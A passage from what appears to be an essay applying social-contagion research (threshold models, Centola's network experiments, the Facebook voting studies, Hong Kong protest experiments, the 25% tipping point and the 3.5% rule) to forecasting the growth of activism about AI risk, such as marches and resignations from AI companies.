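Wan and colleagues also show that a behaviour spreads more easily when participation stays visible for longer. On a random network where everyone has ten contacts, *p₁* must exceed about 11% for a behaviour to spread widely if participants influence others for only one round. If they remain influential for five rounds, about 2.3% is enough. A badge or profile picture that shows for weeks that someone marched could therefore help a movement spread through long ties.

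All these models assume thresholds. *What shifts threshold distributions in social contagions?* (Lazzaro, Mariani and colleagues, 2025) measured them in 399 people. Participants chose between a sure 100 points and a bet on drawing a winning ball from an urn, which paid 300 points or nothing. They said which they would choose if none, one, two, three or all four of their peers took the bet. When they could see that 90% of the balls were winners, 83% needed at most one peer to bet before they would. When the researchers hid the colours of half the balls, that share fell to 36%. Uncertainty can therefore turn something close to a simple contagion into a more complex one.

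Lazzaro and colleagues then ran simulations with the measured thresholds. Long ties never reduced the spread, but they barely increased it when the bet was unattractive, because too few people took the bet for the behaviour to start spreading in any network. The researchers warn that the results may not apply to public or morally charged behaviour, such as marching or resigning.

Long ties therefore probably help any form of AI activism that a reasonable number of people will take up after seeing one contact do it. If almost nobody will join after seeing only one contact take part, organisers need groups of people who know one another. The useful numbers to collect are the share of people who act when exactly one of their contacts has acted, and then the share of those people who are still taking part a few months later.

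### Which parts of AI concern behave like news

AI concern includes behaviours with very different costs, so a single type of contagion is unlikely to fit all of them.

| What spreads | Probable type | Observation that would settle it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hearing a warning | Simple | How many people had mentioned it to someone before they passed it on |
| Becoming worried | Unclear | Whether three sources cause more lasting worry than one source heard three times |
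| Marching | Complex for most people | Turnout after invitations that name one friend who is going, compared with three |
| Quitting an AI company | Complex | Dated departures within each team, compared with that team's usual turnover |
| Changing a vote | Unclear | Repeated interviews with the same voters about how many people they know who vote on AI |

Worry about AI is hard to classify because it takes little effort, but the claim behind it is strange to many people. Some may need to hear it from only one trusted friend, while others wait until they hear it from people who have no connection to one another. Voting is also hard to classify because the ballot is secret, so people can respond to what their friends say about AI but not to how they vote. A vote also depends on how much an issue matters to the voter compared with other issues, so someone can come to share a friend's worry about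 AI without changing their vote.

Organisers could run the test for marches themselves by randomly assigning each supporter an invitation that names either one friend who is going or three. Suppose 4% of people turn up when the invitation names one friend. If each friend had an independent effect, naming three would raise turnout to 1 − 0.96³, or about 11.5%. Turnout near that figure would suggest a simple contagion, while 25% would be strong evidence of reinforcement. Organisers would need to compare one friend with three because a rise in turnout alone fits both types of contagion.

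The same test is impossible for resignations, since researchers can't assign colleagues to quit. Too few people have publicly resigned over AI risk to reveal a pattern, either. Researchers could anonymously survey employees about how many close colleagues would have to leave before they would leave too.

### Telling the types apart in observed data

Suppose data on past resignations show that people are far more likely to leave when three colleagues have left than when one has. Simple contagion can produce this pattern, even though it looks like complex contagion.

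Suppose, with invented numbers, that each departure from a safety team gives every remaining member an independent 10% chance of leaving, and that the chance in product teams is 2%. More people leave safety teams, so safety staff might make up 10% of employees who have seen one colleague leave and 80% of those who have seen three. The chance of leaving would then be 2.8% after one departure and about 23% after three. An analyst who assumed that everyone was alike would expect only 8% after three departures and would wrongly conclude that departures reinforce one another, even though each has an independent effect.

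*Simpson's paradox explains the ubiquity of nonlinear, threshold, and complex contagions* (Hébert-Dufresne, Allard and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically how such mixtures can even look like a sharp threshold. In *Emergent contagion complexity*, Tang, Kaiser and colleagues (2026) produced the illusion in a simulated network with two communities. To detect it, they held back some people's records and tested whether one rule or several predicted them better. This test correctly separated a true complex contagion from two mixed simple ones in simulations, but they have not yet found such a mixture in data on real spreading.

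Methods for classifying how behaviour spreads can also disagree on real data. In *Distinguishing mechanisms of social contagion from local network view*, Andres, Ódor and colleagues (2024) examined 6,274 cases of Twitter users starting to post hashtags of the *gilets jaunes*, the French protest movement that began in 2018. They classified each case as simple, complex or spontaneous, where spontaneous means that the user's contacts played no part. One method classified 79% of the cases as spontaneous, while another classified 71% as simple and only 6% as spontaneous. The correct classifications are unknown, so we can't tell how often either method was right.

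Delay may explain some of the disagreement. A user may decide to post after seeing one friend's message but not do so until four more friends have posted. The record then shows five sources, although one was enough. When Andres and colleagues allowed for such delays, they classified most cases as simple. Anyone studying AI marches should therefore ask people when they decided to go and how many of their friends were going at that point, instead of counting the friends who were there on the day.

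The order in which people join is another clue, and *Distinguishing simple and complex contagion processes on networks* (2023) bases a test on it. News tends to reach people with many contacts early. If joining depends on the fraction of contacts who have joined, those people tend to join late, because one or two participants are a small fraction of their contacts. The clue is weaker for AI protest, since well-connected people may also be more political or live in cities where marches take place.

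Random assignment avoids most of these problems because it separates the effect of extra contacts from the traits of the people who have them. *Direct and Indirect Influence on Likes in Social Media* (2026) cites a nationwide randomised experiment in which several active contacts together had more effect than they would have had if each had acted independently. The sociologist Damon Centola's online experiments also assigned people to networks at random. Without an experiment, the best safeguard is to compare people within the same team, town or age group. If the extra effect of a third contact disappears within groups, the apparent reinforcement probably came from mixing the groups together.

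### How fast each type spreads

A simple contagion spreads through a network in about as many rounds as the network's diameter, the number of steps between the two people furthest apart, according to the lecture slides *complex contagion* (2021). In a well-connected network, the diameter grows with the logarithm of the population. If each person who hears a warning tells nine people who haven't heard it, the warning reaches 340 million people, roughly the population of the United States, in about nine rounds. Reaching ten times as many people takes only about one more round.

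A complex contagion on a clustered network has to move from one neighbourhood to the next, so the time it takes to spread grows in proportion to distance. If 340 million people stood on a square grid and a march spread one step per round from the middle, it would take more than 9,000 rounds to reach the edges. At one round a week, that would be more than 170 years, compared with two months for the warning.

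Real social networks aren't grids, and movements rarely start in one place. With 50 starting points spread evenly over the grid, as many as there were sites in the national walkout, the time falls to about 1,300 weeks, or 25 years. With 1,000 starting points, it falls to less than six years. Long ties can also help. On a ring of a million people who each need two contacts, Eckles and colleagues' results imply that adding random links to the intact ring cuts the time from 500,000 rounds to roughly 10,000, which is still far slower than news spreads.

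These differences affect the doubling time in the time test. On the grid, the number of participants grows with the square of the time. A march that has been spreading for 10 weeks doubles in size in about four more weeks, but one that has been spreading for 100 weeks takes about 41 more. Anyone who assumes the early doubling time will last will expect a mass movement years too soon. Observers can spot this error when the doubling time keeps getting longer while most people still have no friends who march, and when new marchers come mainly from places next to those that already have some.

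## Checking the models against experiments

How quickly participation in a march can spread depends on how people respond when others join, and experiments can measure that response. The most informative experiments randomly assign people to different conditions.

### One friend or several

Damon Centola, who later ran the experiment behind the 25% claim, tested clustering by building social networks. In *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment*, Centola (2010) recruited 1,528 people from health websites and gave each of them six or eight anonymous "health buddies". A person's buddies were often buddies with one another in the clustered networks, but not in the random ones. Centola ran six pairs of networks, with 98 to 144 people in each network.

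One randomly chosen member of each network sent the first invitations to join an online health forum open only to participants in the experiment. Whenever someone registered, their buddies received an invitation. After three weeks, an average of 54% of people in the clustered networks had registered, compared with 38% in the random ones, and registrations had spread more than four times as fast in the clustered networks.

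A second invitation from a different buddy made people significantly more likely to register, and a third raised the likelihood by a smaller amount. The share of registrants who ever returned to the forum also rose with the number of invitations they had received before registering, from fewer than 15% after one to more than 30% after two and 40% after three. This comparison is weaker evidence than the one between networks, because people who registered at the first invitation selected themselves into that group. But it is consistent with the idea that people who join with little support tend to drop out.

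The results also rule out the strictest threshold model, in which everyone needs two invitations before registering. Each network had only one starting point, so nobody could receive two invitations until somebody had registered after one. Under that model, the forum would have stayed empty. But the networks were too small to test Eckles and colleagues' claim that random links spread behaviour faster in large populations when some people act after one contact.

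Registering for a website takes little effort, and Centola expected behaviour that takes more effort to need more reinforcement. Evidence from farmers in Malawi seems to support this. Beaman, BenYishay and colleagues (2020) used threshold models to choose which villagers should learn about a new agricultural technology first, then followed adoption in 200 villages for three years. Many farmers needed to learn about the technology from several people before they adopted it, so a poor choice of first learners could keep adoption low indefinitely.

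Reinforcement can matter even for a small purchase. In *Complex Contagion in Social Networks*, Lee, Lazer and Riedl (2025) analysed a nationwide marketing experiment. Chance determined whether a person had one or two friends who were encouraged to share a coupon for mobile data. When there were two, they amplified each other's influence. This is compatible with the simulations that Lazer and Riedl ran with Wan, in which reinforcement was seldom strong enough to give clustered networks much advantage.

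### Teaching part of a village

Networks of strangers leave out the trust and gossip of real communities. Airoldi and Christakis (2024), in *Induction of social contagion for diverse outcomes in structured experiments*, mapped the friendships of 24,702 people in 176 isolated villages in Honduras. Health workers visited chosen households every month for 22 months to teach them about pregnancy, newborn babies and childhood illness. The share of households visited varied by village, from none to all. In some villages the researchers chose households at random. In others they picked a random household and chose one of its friends. On average, people's friends have more friends than they do, so this second method finds well-connected households without a map of the network.

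The researchers tracked 117 measures of what villagers knew, believed and did, and found a clear effect on only 33, even in the households that received the visits. The visits did teach more people that babies should have only breast milk for six months. About 51% knew this in villages where every household received visits, compared with 30% where none did. Nearly two years of teaching at home is far more than any campaign about AI can offer most people, so a forecast that assumes large changes from a few videos needs strong evidence.

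What villagers learned reached their friends and their friends' friends. Knowledge spread more readily than practices, but practices gained more as the share of visited households rose, as one would expect if people need reinforcement before they change what they do. Airoldi and Christakis did not design the trial to test that explanation.

Choosing friends instead of random households helped a little. On 34 of the 117 measures, it matched the results of random choice with about 7 percentage points fewer households. When the researchers counted only households that had received at least 15 visits, the advantage appeared on 93 measures but averaged about 3 points. Results counted as matching if they did not differ by a statistically significant amount, which is more likely when the data are noisy.

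Hsiao and Christakis (2026) warn that picking the best-connected people may fail when those people are clustered together. AI researchers who follow one another online are a plausible example, because ten endorsements from the same circle may reach few more people than one would.

### Clicking and voting

Political campaigns often count clicks and shares because these are easy to observe. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) measured how far such counts overstate action. On the day of the 2010 US congressional elections, the researchers showed 60 million Facebook users a message encouraging them to vote, with an "I Voted" button and pictures of up to six friends who had already clicked it. About 611,000 users saw the message without the pictures, and 613,000 saw no message.

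The pictures raised the share of people who clicked the button from 18.0% to 20.0%. The researchers then looked up 6.3 million users in public voting records. Among them, the pictures raised actual voting by 0.39 percentage points, about a fifth of the rise in clicks. The message without pictures had no measurable effect on voting.

The message also affected the friends of people who saw it. Ordinary Facebook friends somewhat influenced who clicked the button, but only close friends affected who voted. An average user had about 10 close friends and 139 others. Bond and colleagues estimated that the message brought out 60,000 voters directly and another 280,000 through close friends, a total equal to 0.14% of the voting-age population.

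These figures can't be used in the formula for global cascades, because they don't show how many people each new voter recruits. The 280,000 are friends of everyone who saw the message, including people who would have voted anyway and may simply have reminded somebody. Dividing 280,000 by 60,000 gives nearly five, far above the value of one at which a cascade can take off. A forecaster can use that ratio once, to adjust the effect of a single message, but not at each round of growth.

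The effect was smaller when Jones, Bond and colleagues repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election (*Social influence and political mobilization*, 2017). They matched 15 million users to voting records. After adjusting for whether people had voted in 2010, they found that the messages raised turnout by 0.24 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.44). Without that adjustment, the difference could have been due to chance. They estimated that the messages produced 270,000 extra votes in all, with two extra votes among friends for each person the messages moved directly. The figures may be lower because it is hard to add voters to an election that already has most people's attention, and because the researchers also included users who never logged in that day.

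Jones and colleagues separately tested two parts of the message that the first experiment had combined. A banner at the top of the page, with a button and a link to polling places, also increased voting among recipients' close friends, but stories in the ordinary news feed about friends who had voted did not. A post about a friend's march may go unnoticed in the same way, though the feed stories also lacked the banner's button and link, which could explain the difference.

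### Which message spreads

None of these experiments shows which of many competing messages will become popular. Finding out would require running history several times and comparing the outcomes. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) did this with music in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They set up a website where 14,341 people, most of them from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest also saw how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly split this second group among eight separate "worlds", each with its own download counts starting from zero.

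In every world where people could see the counts, popular songs took a larger share of downloads and unpopular ones a smaller share than when people chose alone. The most popular songs also differed between worlds. The researchers judged a song's quality by how well it did among people who saw no counts. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result could happen. In a second version, the researchers made popularity more visible by listing the songs in order of downloads, and success became more unequal and harder to predict.

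*Leading the Herd Astray* describes a related experiment with 12,207 people in which the researchers reversed the true popularity figures, so that the least popular songs appeared the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, so early popularity figures can cause later success.

Warnings about AI probably work in a similar way. Jacob Coxon's warning reached roughly a hundred times as many people as Mrinank Sharma's. The warnings came months apart, and the news changed in between, so comparing them is less clean than comparing the eight worlds. Still, the music experiment gives us reason not to assume that Coxon's wording explains the gap. A campaign that copies its most successful message may not repeat that success, because it may have been due to chance.

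One response is to make many attempts. If each of 50 messages has an independent 2% chance of spreading widely, there is a 64% chance that at least one will, even though nobody can predict which. Real messages are less independent, because one big news story can draw attention away from all of them. Salganik and colleagues measured each song's share of downloads, not the total number, so their result doesn't show whether anyone can predict how much attention AI risk will get overall.

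### When a larger crowd keeps people at home

Threshold models assume that people become more willing to march as they expect more others to march. Economists call this strategic complementarity. In *Protests as Strategic Games*, Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019) tested the assumption in Hong Kong, where opponents of the Chinese Communist Party marched every year on 1 July. They found that people became less willing to march when they expected more others to march.

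A week before the 2016 march, researchers asked students at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology whether they planned to go and how many other participants in the study they thought were planning to. Accurate guesses earned a small payment. In fact, 17% planned to go, counting both students who said yes and those who thought they were more likely than not to go. The day before the march, the researchers told this figure to a random two-thirds of the students, and two weeks after the march they asked everyone whether they had gone. All three surveys were completed by 1,234 students.

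Most students had guessed lower than 17%, by about nine points on average, while others had guessed far too high. The researchers analysed the two groups separately because opposite effects could have cancelled out. Students who learned that more people were planning to march than they had thought raised their estimates of turnout and became less likely to march. Students who learned that fewer people were planning to march than they had thought became more likely to go. This is strategic substitution, in which other people's participation takes the place of one's own.

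Substitution removes the positive feedback that drives the threshold model, because higher expected turnout then lowers the next turnout instead of raising it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of people would march if they expected nobody else to, that each extra 10 points of expected turnout keeps another 5% of people at home, and that everyone expects the last turnout to repeat. After a march of 4%, the next draws 18%, then 11%, then 14.5%, and turnout settles at about 13%. The curve of next turnout against last turnout crosses the diagonal only there, so there is no tipping point for a few early marchers to push the movement past.

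Cantoni and colleagues suggest three reasons for the result, each with some supporting evidence. First, a student who thinks the march will be large enough can leave it to others, and students who cared more about other people's welfare were more likely to march than those with similar politics who cared less. Second, fear may have played a part, because students thought a larger protest was more likely to succeed but also more likely to bring a government crackdown. Third, marching in a small crowd is a stronger sign of commitment, and those who marched after learning that turnout would be lower than expected had friends with more extreme political views than other marchers did.

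The most obvious biases would have pushed the result the other way. If students had taken a higher figure than they expected as a sign that the cause was more worthwhile, or that the researchers approved of marching, it should have raised turnout. Students reported their own attendance, but a separate test suggested that they answered honestly about nonviolent politics.

A bigger weakness is that only 3% of the students, about 37 people, marched. By a rough calculation, the information had to change turnout by about two percentage points for its effect to be distinguishable from chance. When a study can detect only large effects, its statistically significant estimates are often too high. The direction of the result is therefore more reliable than its size, and the experiment needs to be repeated with more marchers.

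How far the Hong Kong result applies to AI depends on the kind of protest. Cantoni and colleagues expect substitution mainly in long-running movements and under governments that allow some protest. They think complementarity may dominate in a single confrontation that will either topple a dictator or crush the movement. The campaign to limit AI looks more like the first case, since it is legal and its supporters expect to march more than once. But Hong Kong's march was an established event that had drawn hundreds of thousands in some years, so people could count on it happening. Someone deciding whether to join two dozen people outside OpenAI's office may stay away because the protest looks hopeless. Thresholds may matter most while a movement is small, and substitution may set in once it looks strong. In that case, growth would slow earlier than the simple model predicts.

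### Friends and strangers

Cantoni and colleagues cite three other studies from the same period that found social contact increases protest. Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova found that the spread of VK, an online social network, raised protest turnout in Russia. González found that Chilean students were more likely to protest when their peers did. Manacorda and Tesei found a similar result for mobile phones in Africa. These are natural experiments, which use differences that arose without a researcher's intervention. They can show that a network or a phone helped to bring people out, but not why. The people it reached may have learned where to meet, heard more about the government or discovered how many others were going. Only the last explanation bears on the threshold model, so the Russian result doesn't contradict the one from Hong Kong.

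The strongest evidence for the influence of friends comes from the same university. *Persistent Political Engagement* (Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues, 2020) studied whether students who attended the 2017 march would return in 2018. Paying students to protest might have attracted unusual people, so the researchers instead offered some of them HK$350, about US$45, to help estimate the size of the crowd at the 2017 march. To check that the money alone did not make people more political, they made others a similar offer to count passengers at a metro station the following weekend. They divided the students into 98 groups, mostly by subject and year, and varied the share of each group that received the protest offer from none to three-quarters.

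Among the 849 students with complete records, the offer raised attendance at the 2017 march by about 10 percentage points. A year later, with no new payment, attendance among the same students was still about 5 points higher, though their political opinions had barely changed. The students who kept marching were mainly in groups where at least half had received the offer, and those students also reported more new friendships with politically active people.

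Bursztyn and colleagues reconcile this with the earlier experiment by distinguishing friends from the general public. News that a crowd will be large can make one more person seem unnecessary. But friends make marching more enjoyable and easier to arrange, and they notice who stayed at home. The experiment doesn't show which of these reasons matter, and the distinction between friends and the public is an interpretation, because the two studies changed different things in different years. If it is right, telling a supporter that three of their friends are going will work better than telling them that 100,000 strangers are. It would also help explain why a march could spread through the networks in the last section even though a large expected national turnout discourages some people.

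### Using the results for AI

None of these experiments concerned AI, so a forecaster has to decide how to apply each result, and that choice can matter more than the result itself. Suppose a campaign for a march shows 10 million people a message with their friends' faces, and 10,000 of them would have marched without it. If the message raises turnout by 0.24 percentage points, the effect reported in the 2012 Facebook study, it adds 24,000 marchers. But about 74% of the Facebook users were already voting, and at that level a 0.24-point rise multiplies the odds of voting by only about 1.0125. If the message multiplies the odds of marching by the same amount, it adds about 125 people. The second method is usually safer for rare behaviour because it allows for how few people were already close to marching. A forecast that doesn't state its method could be wrong by a factor of nearly 200.

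Turnout estimates also need to allow for people who plan to march but don't. In Hong Kong, 17% of students planned to march and 3% did, roughly one marcher for every six who planned to go. At that rate, the 100,000 pledges that the *March to Stop Superintelligence* requires would bring about 18,000 marchers. That may be too pessimistic, because a pledge is firmer than "more likely than not", and the expected leader of the Hong Kong march withdrew that morning after a threat. For later marches, the rate of return in Bursztyn and colleagues' experiment suggests that about half of the newcomers would come back, and fewer if they first came without friends.

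Tests of messages about AI, such as Wilson's, don't show whether concern passes between people. To find out, researchers could give a text to some members of a friendship group and later survey the others. Protest organisers could repeat the Hong Kong experiment by telling a random half of their supporters how many people have signed up, then comparing attendance between the two halves. If about 3% of supporters normally attend, the organisers would need roughly 5,300 people in each half to reliably detect a one-percentage-point change. At the end of May 2026, the march pledge had about a tenth of the signatures needed for that, so its organisers could have detected only a much larger effect.

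## Judging claims that a fixed share of the population is enough

For the level of participation in the time test, some campaigners cite a finding that a committed minority of 25% can change a whole group's behavior. Others cite the 3.5% rule, the claim that no government withstands a nonviolent campaign in which 3.5% of the population takes part at its peak. In the United States, 25% is about 85 million people and 3.5% is about 12 million. Under the threshold model, there is no reason to expect either figure to hold everywhere, but either might be a good guide in practice, depending on what the researchers counted.

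### Renaming a face

The 25% figure comes from *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018). The researchers recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, group members met in random pairs, and both partners saw a picture of the same face and typed a name for it. Each gained 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents otherwise. Participants saw only their partner's answer, and nobody told them how large the group was. Even so, every group soon settled on a single name.

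Dissenters planted by the researchers then started typing a different name and stuck to it. They made up between 15% and 35% of each group. The researchers ran five pairs of groups. In each pair, dissenters made up less than 25% of one group and 25% or more of the other.

All five smaller minorities failed, including the largest, at 21%. By the end, only about 6% of the other members on average were using the new name, and people who tried it drifted back to the old one. All five larger minorities, ranging from 25% to 31%, won over most of the other members. In one pair of groups, the minority that succeeded had just one more dissenter than the minority that failed.

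Ten groups are a small sample, but Centola and colleagues had predicted a tipping point of about 25% from a model fitted to earlier games, so the result is unlikely to be luck. The experiment shows that this game has a tipping point somewhere between 21% and 25%. Based on their model, the researchers do not expect 25% to be universal.

### Where the 25% comes from

The model appears in *Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018). Each ordinary member remembers the last *M* names that partners used and says whichever was most common. Dissenters always say the new name. With *M* set to 12, this rule predicted about 80% of people's choices in the experiment.

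A short calculation gives the tipping point. Let *c* be the share of the group that is committed to the new name, and let *x* be the share of everyone else who currently use it. The chance that a random partner says the new name is

*h = c + (1 − c)x*

Let *G(h)* be the chance that the new name makes up most of the last *M* names a person heard, with half of all ties going to each name. The group settles where

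*x = G(h)*

This is Granovetter's method again, with *G* in place of the curve of thresholds. If *M* is 12 and 21% of the group is committed, the curve meets the diagonal when about 2% of the others use the new name, so the old name stays in use. The curve moves up as the committed share rises, and at 24.2% it no longer meets the diagonal at the low end, so the new name spreads to everyone.

Changing the assumptions moves the tipping point a long way:

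| What ordinary members do | Committed minority needed |
| --- | --- |
| Remember the last 4 names | Just over 10% |
| Remember the last 12 names | 24% |
| Remember the last 100 names | About 40% |
| Remember 12, and value the new name twice as much as the old | Under 10% |
| Remember 12, and slightly prefer the old name | About 29% |
| Remember 12, and value the old name twice as much as the new | A little over 40% |

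The last two rows come from the calculation above, and the others are from Centola and colleagues. Memory matters because someone who remembers only four names will sometimes hear the new one three times by chance and switch, which almost never happens to someone who remembers 100. People's preferences matter at least as much. If ordinary members already prefer the new option, a tenth of the group can be enough, so a campaign can't tell how many committed supporters it needs until it knows what everyone else thinks of its demand.

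The model also shows that change can be slow even when a minority is above the tipping point. In simulations lasting 45 rounds, the average length of the real games, minorities between 25% and 30% did not always win over the whole group. Change is slow just above the tipping point because the curve is only slightly above the diagonal there. If each round were a monthly conversation about AI, 45 rounds would take almost four years.

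### Other estimates of the tipping point

Before the experiment, estimates of how large a minority must be to change a convention ranged from 10% to 40%. The lowest came from a model that Jierui Xie and co-authors published in 2011. According to Centola and colleagues, it differs from their own model, which gives 24%, only in how ordinary members choose a name. Xie's members pick at random from the names they have heard, so a name can gain ground without being the one that anyone hears most. That assumption accounts for the difference between 10% and 24%. Studies of women in corporate leadership suggested the higher figures of 30% or even 40%.

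In a 2021 laboratory experiment by James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Simon Siegenthaler, people lost money when they departed from what others were doing, while their preferences gradually turned against the existing norm. A threshold model correctly predicted in 96% of cases whether a group would abandon the norm. Many groups kept it even after it had become harmful. This happened even when members set the penalty for nonconformity themselves, because they set it too high. These results support threshold models in general but not any fixed percentage, since the number of people needed depends on the size of the penalty.

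In 2025, Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli, who also worked on the 2018 experiment, reported that groups of language models playing the naming game settle on shared names and that committed minorities can overturn them. The size of minority needed varied with the model and with the name already in use. If the percentage changes between models playing the same game, it is unlikely to hold in a national political dispute.

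### From a name to a law

Players in the naming game earn money only by matching, at 10 cents a match, and have no reason to care whether the face is called Mary or something else. Once a new name is common enough, they earn more by switching to it. A voter who opposes a law on AI gets no such automatic reward for agreeing with a supporter, and may lose friends or income by changing sides.

The dissenters were also unusually reliable, because they worked for the researchers. An ordinary player who insisted on the new name would have lost 10 cents instead of winning 10 at almost every early meeting, and many would presumably have stopped. In politics, a committed minority keeps its position whatever others do, and polls rarely measure that. The 68% of US voters who reportedly supported a pause bill are far more than 25%, but many of them may never act on that opinion or may drop it when their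 own party objects. Asking the same people several times, and checking whether they donated or changed their vote because of AI, would give a better estimate of how many are committed.

Organised opponents also raise the tipping point. If a quarter of the group will never give up the old name, the same calculation puts it at about 29%, a surprisingly small rise. But these opponents only hold their position, whereas AI companies can respond to a growing campaign by hiring lobbyists, advertising and recruiting supporters. If opponents add one committed member for each one the campaign adds, the new name never gains a majority, however large both sides become. A forecast based on 25% therefore assumes that nobody responds to the campaign. That assumption fails if opposition spending or membership rises along with support for the campaign.

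Finally, the experiment's groups were closed, and any two members were equally likely to meet. People who worry about AI mostly talk to each other, so many of their conversations change nobody's mind. A 25% minority spread evenly through a legislature might match the game's conditions better than 25% of a country, because legislators meet repeatedly and gain from forming a majority. Even there, party discipline would make it harder for the minority to win over the rest.

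### What the 3.5% rule counts

The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan spent several years assembling the dataset behind the 3.5% rule, which covers 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. In 2006, Chenoweth was finishing a doctorate on terrorism and doubted that civil resistance worked as well as its advocates said. Stephan challenged Chenoweth to design a study to settle the question, according to Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025).

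The researchers included only campaigns that had at least 1,000 participants and a "maximalist" goal, meaning overthrowing a government, expelling an occupier or seceding from a state. They left out reform movements, including the US civil rights movement, partly because it is harder to say whether those movements succeeded.

A campaign counted as a success only if it achieved its whole goal within a year of its peak and visibly affected the outcome. India's independence movement therefore counts as only a partial success, because the British took more than a year to leave. *Social movements and the (mis)use of research* (Matthews, 2020) gives a looser limit of two years from the end of the campaign. The policy lag is one of the quantities that the time test has to estimate, and either limit caps it in advance. Someone who takes 3.5% from the dataset and assumes that a law will follow within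 a year is treating the researchers' definition of success as a finding.

Chenoweth found the 3.5% figure while preparing a workshop for activists and presented it in a talk in 2013. The figure builds on earlier work by the political scientist Mark Lichbach. According to an introduction by the Commons Library, a collection of resources for activists, participation means the number of people observed at a campaign's largest event, not the total who ever took part. For nonviolent campaigns, that event was usually a demonstration. Many activists learned a different version. In *The rule of 3.5% has been broken* (Tanner, 2021), an organiser at the animal rights group Direct Action Everywhere recalls that Chenoweth's talk referred to "sustained" participation, so the group had aimed for sustained participation.

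Few campaigns have passed the 3.5% threshold. *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2020) reports that the average nonviolent campaign involved about 2% of the population in the 1980s, 2.7% in the 1990s and 1.3% since 2010. The successes above 3.5% include Czechoslovakia's Velvet Revolution, Georgia's Rose Revolution and Lebanon's Cedar Revolution. A perfect record over a few cases is weaker evidence than it sounds. Even if 20 campaigns in a row had succeeded, the true failure rate could be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level.

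Cause and effect may also run the other way. People with high thresholds join when a movement already looks strong and the danger has eased, so a crowd may reach 3.5% because the government is about to fall. Organisers who bring out the same number by other means may not get the same result. According to Matthews, Rupert Read, a spokesperson for the climate movement Extinction Rebellion, observed in 2019 that the successful movements had tried to win over a broad public rather than aim for 3.5%, and that the large crowds were a side effect. Chenoweth has likewise warned that nobody knows whether the rule will hold once people deliberately try to reach 3.5%.

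### Failures above the line and successes below it

*Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, Chenoweth's 2020 paper revisiting the rule, describes 3.5% as a tendency among past movements and warns that reaching it does not guarantee success. Bahrain's uprising of 2011 to 2014 failed even though more than 6% of the population took part at its peak. Tanner reports that Chenoweth identified a second exception in Brunei in 1962, where about 4% took part.

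Brunei and Bahrain were both small monarchies with strong foreign backers. Britain supported Brunei's ruler, and Saudi Arabia sent troops to Bahrain. Foreign backing is a reasonable explanation for these exceptions, since soldiers from abroad have fewer friends and relatives in the crowd. But explaining away each exception after the fact would make any rule seem to hold. Foreign backing is a useful qualification only if forecasters also apply it to campaigns whose outcome they don't yet know.

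Most of the nonviolent movements that succeeded never reached 3.5% of the population. Chenoweth counts about 51% of the nonviolent campaigns that had ended by 2019 as outright successes, 16% as limited successes and 33% as failures. Reaching 3.5% is neither necessary nor sufficient for success. A campaign that treats it as the threshold for success may give up on a smaller protest that could have worked, or stop organising after a large one that has not.

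The success rate of nonviolent campaigns has also fallen, from 65% in the 1990s to below 34% since 2010. Chenoweth attributes this mainly to changes in the movements, which have become smaller and rely more on demonstrations than on strikes or mass disobedience. Governments have also learned to infiltrate movements and provoke them into violence. In Harvard Magazine, Chenoweth adds that large crowds no longer signal the same crisis because the internet has made them easier to gather. A crowd that gathers within days of a social media post may be less likely to return or to strike than one of the same size that formed through months of meetings in workplaces and churches. If that is right, a percentage based on campaigns from before social media is too low for campaigns today, even against the same kind of government.

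### What the dataset may have missed

An armed revolt leaves bodies and news reports even when it fails, but a peaceful campaign that fades away may leave almost no record. A dataset drawn from historical records can therefore miss failed peaceful campaigns and make nonviolence look more successful than it was.

The political scientist Fabrice Lehoucq looked for such gaps in South America and listed 13 missing campaigns. Eleven were nonviolent, and only three of those had succeeded. Chenoweth replied that the first version of the dataset had missed some cases, as first versions usually do, but that Lehoucq might have used different criteria for including them. Alexei Anisin argued more broadly in 2020 that the data omit failed nonviolent revolutions and many successful violent ones. Anisin also objected that the dataset counts some campaigns as nonviolent even though crowds that threw stones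 or burned cars had helped to win them.

Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, tested how much the missing cases matter by reproducing the statistical models from Chenoweth and Stephan's book and adding imaginary failed nonviolent campaigns to the data. On average, adding a single failure was enough to overturn the main finding that nonviolent campaigns succeed more often than violent ones. In the most complete of the original models, the difference was not statistically significant even without added failures. The models therefore cannot establish how well nonviolence works once they account for other influences, such as the size of the country, though this does not show that nonviolence fails.

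Chenoweth and Stephan had anticipated the problem and tested for it by counting half of the violent campaigns as failed nonviolent ones. Violent campaigns still did not succeed more often. Dworschak calls this a useful first step but points out that it compared only success rates and did not account for other differences between campaigns. The dataset has since grown to 628 campaigns up to 2019. Chenoweth later found that organised armed violence appears to reduce a nonviolent movement's chances of success, while the effect of unarmed violence, such as throwing stones or burning cars, is less clear.

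These criticisms concern nonviolence in general more than the 3.5% rule. Historians would find it hard to overlook a failed campaign that put one person in 30 on the streets, so missing cases should weaken the rule less than they weaken the comparison with violent campaigns. Brunei's uprising, however, falls within the years of the original dataset, and the original claim was that no campaign above 3.5% had failed. The researchers must have missed the case, classified it differently or recorded a lower turnout. So few campaigns passed 3.5% that one correction like this would mean they usually succeeded rather than always.

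### From toppling autocrats to regulating an industry

Extinction Rebellion based its strategy partly on the 3.5% rule. It said on its US website that if 3.5% of a population joined sustained resistance, "governments inevitably concede or collapse under the pressure". Matthews, who took part in the movement in New Zealand, objects that the data behind the rule include no nonviolent campaign from the United States, Britain, Australia, New Zealand, France or Italy. They also include no campaign for environmental laws and no strike for better pay. When asked in 2016 whether the results applied to such causes, Chenoweth said "we don't know yet".

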